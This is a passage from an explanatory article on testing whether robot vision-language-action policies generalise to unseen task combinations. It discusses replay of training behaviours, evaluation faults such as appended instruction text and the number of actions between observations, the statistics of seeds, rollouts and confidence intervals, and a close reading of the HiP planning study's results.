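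These labels depend on human judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. The two agreed on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour in 90.6% of cases. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.78. Given how often each annotator used each label, they would have agreed in about 58% of cases by chance, and κ is the share of the remaining 42 points that they achieved:

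κ = (90.6 − 58) / (100 − 58) ≈ 0.78

They agreed less often, in 73.5% of cases, when choosing among all seven detailed labels. The total for familiar behaviour is therefore more reliable than its breakdown by type.

When Chen and colleagues swapped the target with another object, the robot usually went to the target's old place (25 of 30 rollouts). When they moved only the target, by 10 cm, the robot usually followed it (also 25 of 30). They then put the wrong object in the target's usual place and shifted it by 10 cm. In all nine rollouts, the robot adjusted its reach and picked up the wrong object. The robot was therefore not repeating fixed movements, and the policy seems to have memorised which place to go to and used the camera to get there accurately.

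The robot also responded to the instruction. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, it did a different trained task in 21 of 30 rollouts. A policy that ignored language would have stayed with the original task. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) gave models the instruction for another trained task in the same scene. The models completed the requested task in 76% to 99% of rollouts and never did the original one. This is good evidence that language affects what these models do, but a model that used the instruction to look up a training sequence would produce the same result, because every instruction came from training.

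Chen and colleagues also replaced π0.5's internal representation of the scene and instruction with one computed for a different task, while leaving the real scene unchanged. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task.

They compared the Goal rollouts labelled as familiar behaviour with the training demonstrations, using a measure of distance between movements that allows for differences in speed. Of 99 usable rollouts, 87 were closest to a demonstration of the task that the annotator had named, which supports the annotator's choice of task. But being closest to a demonstration is not by itself evidence of replay, because even a rollout that succeeds at something new has a closest demonstration.

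### Training that makes the scene matter

Chen and colleagues attribute the replay to the training data. In standard LIBERO, each instruction usually goes with one narrow family of movements, so a policy can fit the demonstrations by linking the instruction to a movement. More demonstrations of the same kind did not help. With the number of training steps fixed, every score for swapped positions and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below the standard score as the data increased from 25% to 100% of the original set.

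Their remedy is to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. They mirrored the training scenes, shifted some objects where necessary, replayed the transformed movements with a controller, and kept the ones that succeeded. Each training update also paired a demonstration with its transformed version. Averaged over the four suites and three training runs, success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% on new tasks. The extra data alone raised success with swapped positions to about 56%, so the pairing contributed only a little.

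The new scenes have to look different enough from the old ones. In an early version for the Object suite, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes front to back, and standard success fell from 94% to 24%. They explain that the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image, so the images did not show which of two opposite movements was right.

On a real robot arm, π0.5 trained with 400 demonstrations in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 rollouts with objects in new positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts and trained in pairs, it succeeded in 35 of 40.

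These gains make it unlikely that most of the failures came from impossible test scenes. The gains also depended on what the new data varied. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination in a Spatial instruction, the original policy still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the retrained policy did so in 3 of 30. When they changed the name of the object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training names the same black bowl, so a policy can fit those data without using the object's name.

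### Starting positions outside the stored ones

Conditions that evaluators never thought of as part of a test can also make it misleading. Ide and colleagues varied three such conditions but kept the models the same. For the Object suite, they moved each target to five new positions, 4 to 12 cm from the original, which gave 50 combinations of task and position. They kept the 27 on which a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time, taking this as evidence that the task could be done from those positions.

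The table gives success on the standard and new starting positions, for two settings of the number of actions the robot executes before it looks at the scene again. SmolVLA-LP is a version of SmolVLA trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, another extension of LIBERO.

| Model | Default number of actions | Standard, default | New positions, default | Standard, 10 actions | New positions, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
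| π0 | 50 | 70.5% | 8.6% | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 74.8% | 13.3% | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 50 | 87.2% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| X-VLA | 30 | 99.0% | 22.3% | 97.8% | 22.1% |

With 10 actions between observations, X-VLA and π0.5 both score about 98% on the standard test, but from the new positions X-VLA scores 22.1% and π0.5 scores 89.5%. Choosing positions by another model's success could favour models similar to it, so Ide and colleagues repeated the selection with other models and thresholds. Wherever the selection covered at least three tasks, π0.5 led X-VLA by 59.5 to 71.0 percentage points.

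π0.5's 89.5% seems to conflict with its 18.2% in the Object suite when objects swap places. But Ide and colleagues moved only the target, as in the 10 cm test that π0.5 usually passed, while a swap puts another object where the target used to be. Robustness to small movements is a poor guide to whether the policy will choose the right object.

Further training can reduce success from new positions while the standard score stays the same. When Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on 200 scripted demonstrations of one task, its standard score remained at 100%, but its success from new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Further training on the benchmark's human demonstrations reduced success from new positions much less, by an average of 6.6 points over the ten tasks.

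### Extra words in the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the robustness benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* because success rates above 95% might hide weaknesses. It has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, with changes to the camera, lighting and other conditions. Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of the variants also have extra text in the instruction. This text is the variant's settings, which the program that makes the variants adds to the end of the instruction, so an instruction to put alphabet soup in the basket might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381".

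Ide and colleagues removed this text and retested ten models. SmolVLA's success rate rose by 18 to 41 percentage points, depending on the suite, and SmolVLA-LP's rose by 28 to 52, including a rise from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object variants. The other eight models' success rates changed by at most 8.2 points. The fault was large enough to reverse a ranking. With both models at their default settings, π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points on the Object variants with the extra text and trailed it by 12.4 without it.

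The settings did not cause the failures. On a sample of 100 Object variants, SmolVLA-LP scored 10.0% with the original text, 62.3% with that text removed, and 11.3% when Ide and colleagues replaced the text with the same number of ordinary words. On the standard Object suite, adding two neutral words such as "instead presumably" cut SmolVLA-LP's success rate from 87.4% to 11.4%. SmolVLA fell from 69.0% to 37.2%, and none of the other six models tested lost more than 5 percentage points.

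Evaluators who saw only the original LIBERO-Plus scores might have wrongly concluded that SmolVLA-LP could not handle a new camera angle. A seen-versus-unseen test can mislead in the same way if the held-out tasks have longer or more awkward instructions than the training tasks.

### Actions between observations

Vision-language-action models usually predict a series of actions from each observation. At LIBERO's 20 actions per second, a robot that executes 50 actions from one observation moves for 2.5 seconds without new information.

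For π0.5, taking a new observation after every 10 actions cut the gap between scores from standard and new positions from 45.5 to 8.7 points. An evaluator using the default setting could easily have mistaken most of that gap for memorisation. But the same change widened the gap for π0 from 61.9 to 74.4 points, because its score from standard positions improved more than its score from new ones. The gap for X-VLA barely changed, so infrequent observation doesn't explain its failures.

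Observing more often can lower a model's score. On the Long suite, executing only 5 actions before observing again raised the scores of the five models whose default is 50, but X-VLA's score fell from 91.0% at its default of 30 to 58.2%. In SimplerEnv, another simulator, X-VLA on one type of robot scored 0% with 5 actions and 94% with 30.

### A procedure for checking failures

Suppose the kitchen robot learned "rinse, weigh, put on the shelf" and fails when told to "weigh, rinse, put on the shelf". Evaluators can look for the cause in five steps.

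1. Print what the model receives. The log should record the instruction at the point where it enters the policy, next to the task that the software scores. It should also include the camera images, the number of actions between observations, and the constants that scale the policy's inputs and outputs. Replacing those constants, with no change to the model, cost π0.5 17 to 48 points on new positions in Ide and colleagues' tests.
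2. Run an oracle that reads the same delivered instruction. It should attempt both the seen and the unseen tasks, because a fault may affect only one set. Where a script is too difficult to write, a different policy that succeeds at the task can serve as evidence that it is possible, as VLA-JEPA did.
3. Label a sample of failures. Useful labels for the kitchen robot are the old order, another trained sequence, the right order with a failed movement, and no coherent movement. A second person should label some of the same rollouts independently. How many rollouts to label depends on how precise the estimate needs to be.
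4. Compare the failures with the nearest training trajectories. The distance from a failed rollout to its nearest demonstration means little without a baseline, so evaluators should also measure how far demonstrations of the same task lie from one another. A failure within that range is much better evidence of replay than one far outside it.
5. Vary one condition at a time, such as the starting positions, the wording or the number of actions between observations. Each comparison should use the same policy and, where possible, the same starting states, with seen and unseen tasks under every setting.

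The order of the steps matters because a delivery fault can look exactly like replay. If the software gives the kitchen robot the old instruction, the robot will rinse the mug before weighing it, annotators will label the rollout as the old order, and the movement will be close to a training demonstration. Only the log or the oracle would show that the robot followed the instruction it received.

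Other evaluators need the same information to repeat the test. Ide and colleagues recommend reporting the starting states, the instruction given to the model, the number of actions between observations, and how many actions the robot executes per second. They also recommend reporting the time limit, the format of the model's actions, how the researchers paired rollouts for comparison, and the rule for choosing which version of the model to test.

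## Counting seeds, tasks and rollouts

Even a flawless test gives a somewhat different gap on each run, because chance affects the result at several points. Evaluators usually repeat the test with several seeds and average the results, but "three seeds" can mean quite different things depending on what the seed changed.

### What a new seed changes

In the kitchen test, a new seed could change any of these:

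- the training run, through the order of the demonstrations and the random initial values of new network layers
- the draw of test tasks
- the starting states, such as where the mug stands on the counter
- the choice of held-out combinations, such as one diagonal of the grid instead of another

Some papers vary several sources of randomness at once. *In-Context VLA* (2026) retrained three policies with three seeds each, and every seed changed the data order, the initial values and the starting conditions of the evaluation. The spread between its scores reflects all three, so a reader can't tell which matters most. *LeapBot-JAC* (2026), by contrast, trained with only one seed. It averages four rounds of 50 real-robot trials per task and states that these rounds are not independent training seeds.

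Changing the seed may also have no effect. *RoboScope Kit* (2026) reports three launches of the official evaluation on LIBERO's Long suite. All three succeeded on the same 451 of 500 rollouts, so pooling them into 1,500 rollouts would add no information. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) explains how this can happen. The evaluation program fixed the simulator's seed at 0 and the policy's outputs were deterministic, so changing only the evaluation seed would have repeated every rollout.

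### One variance term for each source

Suppose that an unseen score has a standard deviation of σ_H between choices of held-out combinations, σ_R between training runs, σ_K between tasks and σ_N between single rollouts of the same task. If these sources act independently, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ_H²/*H* + σ_R²/*R* + σ_K²/*K* + σ_N²/*N*

where *H*, *R*, *K* and *N* are the total numbers of held-out sets, training runs, test tasks and rollouts. The standard error is the square root of the sum. The same formula works for a gap if each σ describes the variation of the gap.

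The table uses invented standard deviations of 8 points between held-out sets, 5 between training runs, 15 between tasks and 42 between rollouts.

| Design | Held-out sets | Training runs | Tasks | Rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.6 points |
| Ten times the rollouts | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 10.6 points |
| Four training runs on one split | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.7 points |
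| Four training runs, each on its own split | 4 | 4 | 40 | 1,000 | 5.4 points |

The extra 9,000 rollouts barely help here because they shrink only a term that was already tiny. The last two designs need the same number of training runs and rollouts, but the last one also averages over held-out sets and tasks.

Variation across seeds, tasks or rollouts matters only if the evaluators' claim extends beyond the ones they tested. If they claim only that one trained policy does well on ten particular tasks, rollouts are the only source of uncertainty.

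### The standard error of a gap

When the seen and unseen rollouts are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√( *S*(1 − *S*)/*n*_S + *U*(1 − *U*)/*n*_U )

where *n*_S and *n*_U are the numbers of rollouts. For the kitchen robot's 90 out of 100 on seen pairs and 60 out of 100 on unseen ones, this gives 5.7 points. The gap of 30 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 19 to 41.

Evaluators can often do better by pairing. They might give a seen and an unseen instruction from the same starting scene, or run two copies of a policy, one trained on the held-out combinations and one not, from the same starting states. If *b* of the *n* pairs succeed only under the first condition and *c* only under the second, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

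√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a modified π0.5 with the official one on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. Only the modified policy succeeded on 661 variants and only the official one on 484, so the modified policy's success rate was 1.76 percentage points higher. The paired standard error of this difference is 0.34 points, while the formula for independent rollouts would give 0.50. Matching the paired precision without pairing would take more than twice as many rollouts.

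McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. In one comparison in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a new policy succeeded where the old one failed in 19 pairs, and the reverse happened in 8. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 5.2% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong.

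Training runs can also be paired. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) compares policies with and without an extra stage of pre-training, using the same three seeds and data orders for both. On LIBERO-Plus, the policies averaged 87.0% without the extra stage and 88.8% with it, with standard deviations between runs of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The improvements within each seed were 1.6, 1.9 and 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. For a seen-versus-unseen test, evaluators should likewise compute the gap for each training run and study how the gaps vary.

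### Why four runs need 3.18

Many papers report a 95% interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) does for its training runs. The 1.96 is correct when the true standard deviation is known. When evaluators have to estimate it from four runs, the estimate is often too small, so the interval contains the true mean only about 86% of the time.

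Student's t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier:

| Training runs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for a 95% interval | 12.71 | 4.30 | 3.18 | 2.78 | 2.26 |

Suppose four runs of the kitchen test give gaps of 9, 12, 18 and 25 points. The mean is 16, the standard deviation is 7.1 and the standard error is 7.1/√4 = 3.5. The correct 95% interval uses the t multiplier for four runs, 3.18, and is about 5 to 27 points. Using the normal multiplier, 1.96, would give 9 to 23.

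The correction assumes that the results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If some runs generalise and others fail completely, the mean describes neither group, so evaluators should publish the score of every run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also warns against concluding from a few runs that variance is low. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, asks researchers with three training seeds to report the range and state that it is not an interval.

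### When to use a Wilson interval

A single success rate needs a different method. The simple formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when *p* is close to 0 or 1. For a policy that fails all 10 of its rollouts, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 10 failures proved that success was impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

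*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists confidence intervals for the success rate over 10 trials. The interval is 0% to 28% with no successes, 24% to 76% with five, and 72% to 100% with ten. Twenty rollouts do not narrow it much. A policy that succeeds in 14 of 20 has an interval of 48% to 85%, or roughly 20 points either way.

Wilson intervals suit success rates on one task or one fixed set of tasks, particularly with fewer than about 100 rollouts. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about single tasks. With 100 episodes and 50% success, the interval is about 10 percentage points either way. Wilson intervals treat every rollout as independent, so they leave out the variation between training runs and between tasks.

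### How many rollouts a gap needs

Before running a test, evaluators should decide how small a gap they want to be able to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the gap is real, the test will find it statistically significant (at the 5% level) in 80% of repetitions. For an average success rate *p* and a gap δ, the number of rollouts needed on each side is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

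At about 70% success, this gives:

| Gap to detect | Rollouts on each side |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,300 |
| 10 points | about 330 |
| 20 points | about 80 |

Halving the gap a test must detect quadruples the number of rollouts it needs. With 100 rollouts each on seen and unseen combinations, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 18 percentage points, and with 20 each it is about 40. Many real-robot tests therefore cannot distinguish a policy with no gap from one with a substantial gap.

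Pairing lowers these numbers, and how much depends on how often the two conditions disagree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that telling 50% from 70% takes 93 rollouts per side without pairing, but 57 pairs if the conditions disagree in 30% of pairs. By the same formula, a 10-point gap would take about 233 pairs at that disagreement rate. If the conditions disagree in 50% of pairs, pairing doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed.

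### Seven combinations remain seven

The sample sizes above assume that every rollout is independent evidence. If evaluators run 1,000 rollouts on 7 held-out combinations, about 143 on each, they can estimate the success rates on those 7 precisely, but they still have a sample of only 7 unseen combinations. If success rates vary between combinations with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 7 has a standard error of at least 15/√7 = 5.7 points, however many rollouts they run.

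π0.5's results on CoMani show how much this matters. Luo and Wang gave each of the six held-out tasks in their first suite 30 rollouts, and the published rates correspond to 24, 24, 25, 10, 2 and 2 successes. The average is 48.3%. A Wilson interval on all 180 rollouts runs from 41% to 56%. An interval based on the six task averages, with the t-value for six numbers, runs from 9% to 87%. The seen score of 91.1% is above even that wide interval, so π0.5 probably does have a gap.

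The bootstrap does the same job without assuming a bell shape:

1. Put all the rollouts of each held-out combination in one group.
2. Draw as many groups as there are combinations, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the average success rate of the drawn groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

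For the six CoMani tasks, this gives an interval of about 20% to 73%. It is narrower than the t-based interval because the bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with so few groups. If the evaluators also have several training runs, they should resample those too. Ide and colleagues resampled training runs for their fine-tuned policies, and kept the three rollouts from each starting state together so that 60 rollouts from 20 states still counted as 20 states.

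Wilcox and colleagues pooled the 1,000 rollouts on MESA's composite suite for one arm, which gives an interval of about 3 points either side of π0.5's 46.7% success rate. Those rollouts cover 20 tasks, and π0.5 averaged 65.3% on tasks with familiar structures and 18.8% on tasks with longer ones. Treating the 20 tasks as a random sample would widen the interval to about 10 points either way, even if π0.5 had the same success rate on every task within each group. The narrow interval is appropriate for a claim about those 20 tasks.

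Clustering does not always make such a large difference. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* ran each policy three times from each of 2,000 LIBERO scenes. It reported an improvement of 0.47 points, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.82 when resampling scenes and 0.07 to 0.98 when resampling whole tasks. Evaluators can easily compute both intervals.

### How much the draw of tasks matters

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, measured how much the choice of tasks alone changes the success rate. Their benchmark builds long office tasks for language-model agents by joining reusable skills, such as normalising records and adding up totals. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 finance tasks, and it succeeded on 42.6%. They then shuffled the 500 results 1,000 times, each time computing the success rate on the first 50 tasks, the first 300 and so on. The middle 90% of these rates ran from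 36.0% to 48.0% with 50 tasks and from 41.0% to 44.3% with 300.

A benchmark with 50 tasks could thus report a score 6 points too high or too low because of which tasks were drawn. Scores would vary even more with a truly random draw, for two reasons. First, Liu and colleagues balanced each sample across three task families, where the agent's success rates were 50/167, 1/167 and 162/166. An unbalanced draw of 50 new tasks would give a range of roughly 31% to 54%. Second, they drew from a fixed pool, so a sample of 300 contains most of it. With 300 new tasks, balanced in the same way, the range would be about 40% to 45%.

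If evaluators know that some kinds of task are much harder than others, fixing the share of each kind roughly halves the spread at 50 tasks without extra runs.

### How much training runs differ

Training runs can differ greatly in how well they generalise. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the examples and the initial values of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. If the researchers had trained only one model, they could have concluded either that BERT handles some of these swaps or that it handles none.

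Abramov (2026), in *Complexity Induction*, found a similar spread with a small image network trained to name coloured shapes. He held out 2 of 12 colour-shape pairs and trained the network 80 times, with labels that gave partial credit to classes sharing a colour or shape. Accuracy on the held-out pairs ranged from below 10% to above 90%. It also depended on which pairs he held out. Average accuracy was 70.8% on red circles and 56.7% on yellow triangles, but when he held out green circles and blue triangles instead, it was 41.9% and 0.2%.

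Two recent robot studies report much less variation. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) trained two policies five times each and found standard deviations of at most 0.7 points on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. *DINO-WAM* (2026) trained three policies three times each and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6 points on LIBERO-PRO and 1.2 to 1.7 on LIBERO-Plus.

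These scores are averages over many tasks, so two runs can get the same score while differing on individual tasks. BERT's runs were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of the harder test and differed widely only on the sixth. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that a policy's success on any particular held-out combination is stable.

Part of the observed spread between runs also comes from the test itself. Even if every run had a true success rate of 70%, scores from 500 independent rollouts each would have a standard deviation of 2 points. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this test noise from real differences between trained models. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.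 Removing the part due to the limited test set reduced these to 0.21 and 2.08, so test noise accounted for most of the variation only in the smaller model.

### What current guidance recommends

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends confidence intervals and effect sizes instead of single scores and verdicts of "significant" or "not significant". It found substantial uncertainty in median scores even with 50 training runs. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This gives narrower intervals, but it is poorly suited to comparing seen and unseen combinations. If a policy fails completely on a quarter of the unseen combinations, the interquartile mean may discard those failures.

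*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting counts as well as percentages. In its example, one policy makes a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. The success rates differ by almost 19 percentage points, but there is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better. The same success rates over more attempts would be stronger evidence that the first policy is better.

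*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* summarises later advice, including the practice of a Toyota Research Institute team that runs 50 rollouts per task and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation. The survey itself proposes about 100 real rollouts to estimate a single success rate. For new objects, it uses the number of objects, not trials, as the sample size, so 20 objects with five trials each give an interval of about 20 points either way, and narrowing that to 10 points takes 93 objects. The same reasoning applies to held-out combinations. Nobody has yet run the full protocol.

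*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, adds that trials can be correlated because they share a setup or operator, and that the number of trials should depend on the expected effect size. It also mentions an audit of LIBERO results that found many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

For a seen-versus-unseen test, this advice means publishing the successes and attempts for every combination and training run, along with the number of held-out sets. Readers can then compute whichever interval suits the claim. They also need to know how much of the task space the training data covered, since that determines what the held-out combinations represent.

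### The cost of retraining

The practical objection is that large policies are expensive to train. Four training runs on each of four splits would mean 16 runs, and many groups can afford only one. This objection has several partial answers.

Evaluators can choose to repeat only the last stage of training. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to design teams of language-model agents, repeated the final stage three times from the same checkpoint. The average lead on one arithmetic test over the three runs was 0.06 points, which showed that an earlier lead of 0.34 points was noise. McCoy and colleagues also repeated only fine-tuning and still found very large variation. This approach does not measure any variation from pretraining.

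Researchers can also repeat the experiment on a smaller model, as *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) did with a 2-billion-parameter model. That model's average score on compositional tests of images and text had a standard deviation of only 0.27 points over three runs. But the larger version of BERT varied about ten times as much between runs as the smaller one, so a small model's variation may not reliably predict a large model's.

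Researchers who have enough compute for four runs should usually use a different split for each, as in the variance table. The variation in results then reflects both training and the choice of combinations, although four runs are not enough to separate the two effects when each run uses a different split.

On real robots, rollouts also take a lot of time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks under its protocol would take 942 rollouts, or about 16 hours at one minute each. A sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the number of rollouts. The survey describes a study in which establishing a difference took 80 trials when they were scored as success or failure, and 18 when they were graded for partial progress. Evaluators must choose the stopping rule in advance and use an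 interval designed for it, because an ordinary Wilson interval is not valid after early stopping.

Researchers who can do only one training run can still publish a useful result if they limit their claims to that run. *NoTVLA* (2025) describes its scores as estimates for a single trained checkpoint that do not include variation between training runs. It treats its 20-trial real-robot results as checks on deployment, not as its main evidence of generalisation.

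## One published study read from start to finish

In *Compositional Foundation Models for Hierarchical Planning*, Ajay, Han and colleagues (2023) tested a robot system called HiP on seen and unseen combinations in three simulated environments. The study follows a common design in which a sampler draws tasks at random, some of them count as unseen, and a table gives two averages per environment. Robot policies have improved a great deal since 2023, so the scores are useful mainly for what a reader can infer from them.

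### The system

HiP divides a long task among three models that were trained separately. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo breaks the written goal into subgoals. A video model, pretrained on the first-person videos of the Ego4D collection, generates a short video of the next subgoal being reached, starting from the current camera image. An inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one image to the next, turns the video into robot movements. The three models' outputs can conflict, for example when the language model generates a subgoal that makes no sense in the scene, so HiP uses feedback from the later stages to refine the earlier plans. Shipps (2024) explains in *Multiple AI models help robots execute complex plans more transparently* that this arrangement is appealing because it needs no training data that pair images, language and actions, which are expensive to collect.

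### Three samplers and the size of their spaces

Each environment has its own sampler.

| Environment | What the sampler draws | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 3 of 10 colours, and relations such as "on" or "right of" | 120 |
| Objects | 7 of 55 objects | 202,927,725 |
| Kitchen | 4 of 7 subtasks, such as opening the microwave | 35 |

The tasks also contain complications. A block of the right colour may be missing, so the robot has to paint a white one by putting it in a bowl of that colour. Dirty objects have to go into a cleaning box before the brown box, and some kitchen steps are already complete at the start.

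The coverage formula for random draws, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, shows how differently the three spaces behave. After 1,000 random tasks in each environment, the expected coverage is:

| Piece of a task | Number possible | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen sets of four subtasks | 35 | 100% |
| Sets of three block colours | 120 | 99.98% |
| Pairs of objects | 1,485 | 100% |
| Triples of objects | 26,235 | 74% |
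| Groups of four objects | 341,055 | 10% |
| Whole sets of seven objects | 202,927,725 | 0.0005% |

A new set of seven objects is therefore new only as a complete set. About 96% of random test tasks would share at least four of their seven objects with at least one training task, and almost every pair of objects in them would have appeared together in training.

### How the unseen tasks were kept new

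Ajay and colleagues state that the test tasks contain novel combinations of block colours, object categories and kitchen subtasks. They do not explain how they enforced this, and how much this omission matters depends on the environment.

Overlap between the training and test combinations hardly matters for objects. If the researchers drew 1,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks independently, the chance that even one set of seven objects appeared in both would be about 0.5%.

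Independent draws would have produced no new sets in the kitchen, because 1,000 tasks cover all 35 sets many times over. The same is nearly true for blocks. The researchers must therefore have withheld some sets, or else "novel" refers to something finer, such as the colours together with their relations. If they didn't withhold whole sets, a policy that looks up stored sequences would do as well on the unseen tasks as on the seen ones.

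Even a properly withheld set of four kitchen subtasks is close to the training data. Swapping one of its subtasks for one of the three left out gives 12 other sets, each sharing three subtasks with it. Unless most of those 12 sets were also withheld, a policy that has memorised groups of three subtasks needs to add only one more.

### The scores

Ajay and colleagues evaluated each system on 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen tasks, repeated this over 4 seeds, and reported the mean and standard error. They compared HiP with six other systems. Transformer BC and Gato predict the next action directly, while Trajectory Transformer and Action Diffuser model whole trajectories. These four received the correct subgoals from an oracle, and the researchers also ran HiP with those subgoals. UniPi generates a video of the entire task without a language planner, and SayCan has a language model choose among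 available skills.

| System | Blocks, seen | Blocks, unseen | Objects, seen | Objects, unseen | Kitchen, seen | Kitchen, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer BC (oracle subgoals) | 8.3 ± 1.9 | 5.1 ± 1.6 | 10.2 ± 2.9 | 7.3 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 21.6 | 32.1 ± 24.2 |
| Gato (oracle subgoals) | 31.2 ± 2.4 | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 37.9 ± 3.3 | 36.5 ± 3.2 | 70.2 ± 10.8 | 66.8 ± 12.2 |
| Trajectory Transformer (oracle subgoals) | 22.1 ± 2.1 | 22.3 ± 2.5 | 30.5 ± 2.3 | 29.8 ± 2.9 | 66.4 ± 20.7 | 52.1 ± 22.3 |
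| Action Diffuser (oracle subgoals) | 21.6 ± 2.6 | 18.2 ± 2.3 | 29.2 ± 2.4 | 27.6 ± 2.1 | 65.9 ± 23.2 | 55.1 ± 22.8 |
| HiP (oracle subgoals) | 81.2 ± 1.8 | 79.6 ± 1.9 | 91.8 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 2.3 | 92.8 ± 7.1 | 89.8 ± 7.6 |
| UniPi | 37.2 ± 3.8 | 35.3 ± 3.2 | 44.1 ± 3.1 | 44.2 ± 2.9 | 74.6 ± 14.8 | 73.4 ± 11.2 |
| SayCan | 67.2 ± 3.3 | 62.8 ± 3.7 | 70.3 ± 2.6 | 66.9 ± 2.8 | – | – |
| HiP | 74.3 ± 1.9 | 72.8 ± 1.7 | 75.0 ± 2.8 | 75.4 ± 2.6 | 85.8 ± 9.4 | 83.5 ± 10.2 |

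On blocks, HiP scores 1.5 points lower on unseen colour sets than on seen ones. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of this gap is √(1.9² + 1.7²), or about 2.6. With two groups of four seeds, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.45, so the interval runs from roughly −5 to 8 points. HiP may lose anywhere from nothing to several points on new colour sets.

The other systems have no detectable gap either. Of the 23 gaps in the table, the largest relative to its standard error is Transformer BC's on block tasks, at 3.2 points with a standard error of 2.5. HiP is therefore not unusual in showing no measurable loss. For Transformer BC, the lack of a measurable loss is also weak evidence of generalisation, because it succeeds so rarely on seen block tasks that its gap could not have exceeded 8.3 points.

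Nineteen of the 23 gaps are positive, including all seven in the kitchen. The systems may have been tested on the same tasks, so the 23 results may not be independent, but the pattern is consistent with a small loss on unseen tasks that the test was too imprecise to confirm.

### Error bars that look too wide

Transformer BC has the largest gap in the table, 16.3 points in the kitchen. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 32 points, so the gap is only about half a standard error from zero.

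But an error bar that wide is odd. If 21.6 is the standard error over 4 seeds, the standard deviation between seeds is 21.6 × √4, or about 43 points. With a mean of 48.4%, that would take something like two seeds at 11% and two at 86%, each averaged over 1,000 tasks. Seeds can vary that much, and BERT's spread on swapped sentences was about as large. On blocks, though, the error bar for the method that averaged 48.4% here implies a spread of only about 4 points.

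The kitchen error bars may measure something else, such as the spread between single episodes. If a robot has an independent 48.4% chance of completing each of four subtasks, the share it completes per episode has a standard deviation of 25 points, which is close to the reported 21.6. This explanation is inferred from the size of the numbers. It fits three of the baselines fairly well but not Gato or HiP, whose bars are much narrower than the calculation predicts.

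If the bars are standard errors, Transformer BC's 16-point drop is indistinguishable from noise, and HiP's 2.3-point kitchen gap is compatible with a loss of more than 30 points. If the bars instead show the spread between episodes, the uncertainty from sampling 1,000 tasks on each side is only about 1 point, and Transformer BC's drop is almost certainly real for the models tested.

It is also unclear whether a new seed meant a new training run or only a new draw of test tasks.

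### Where a gap could have come from
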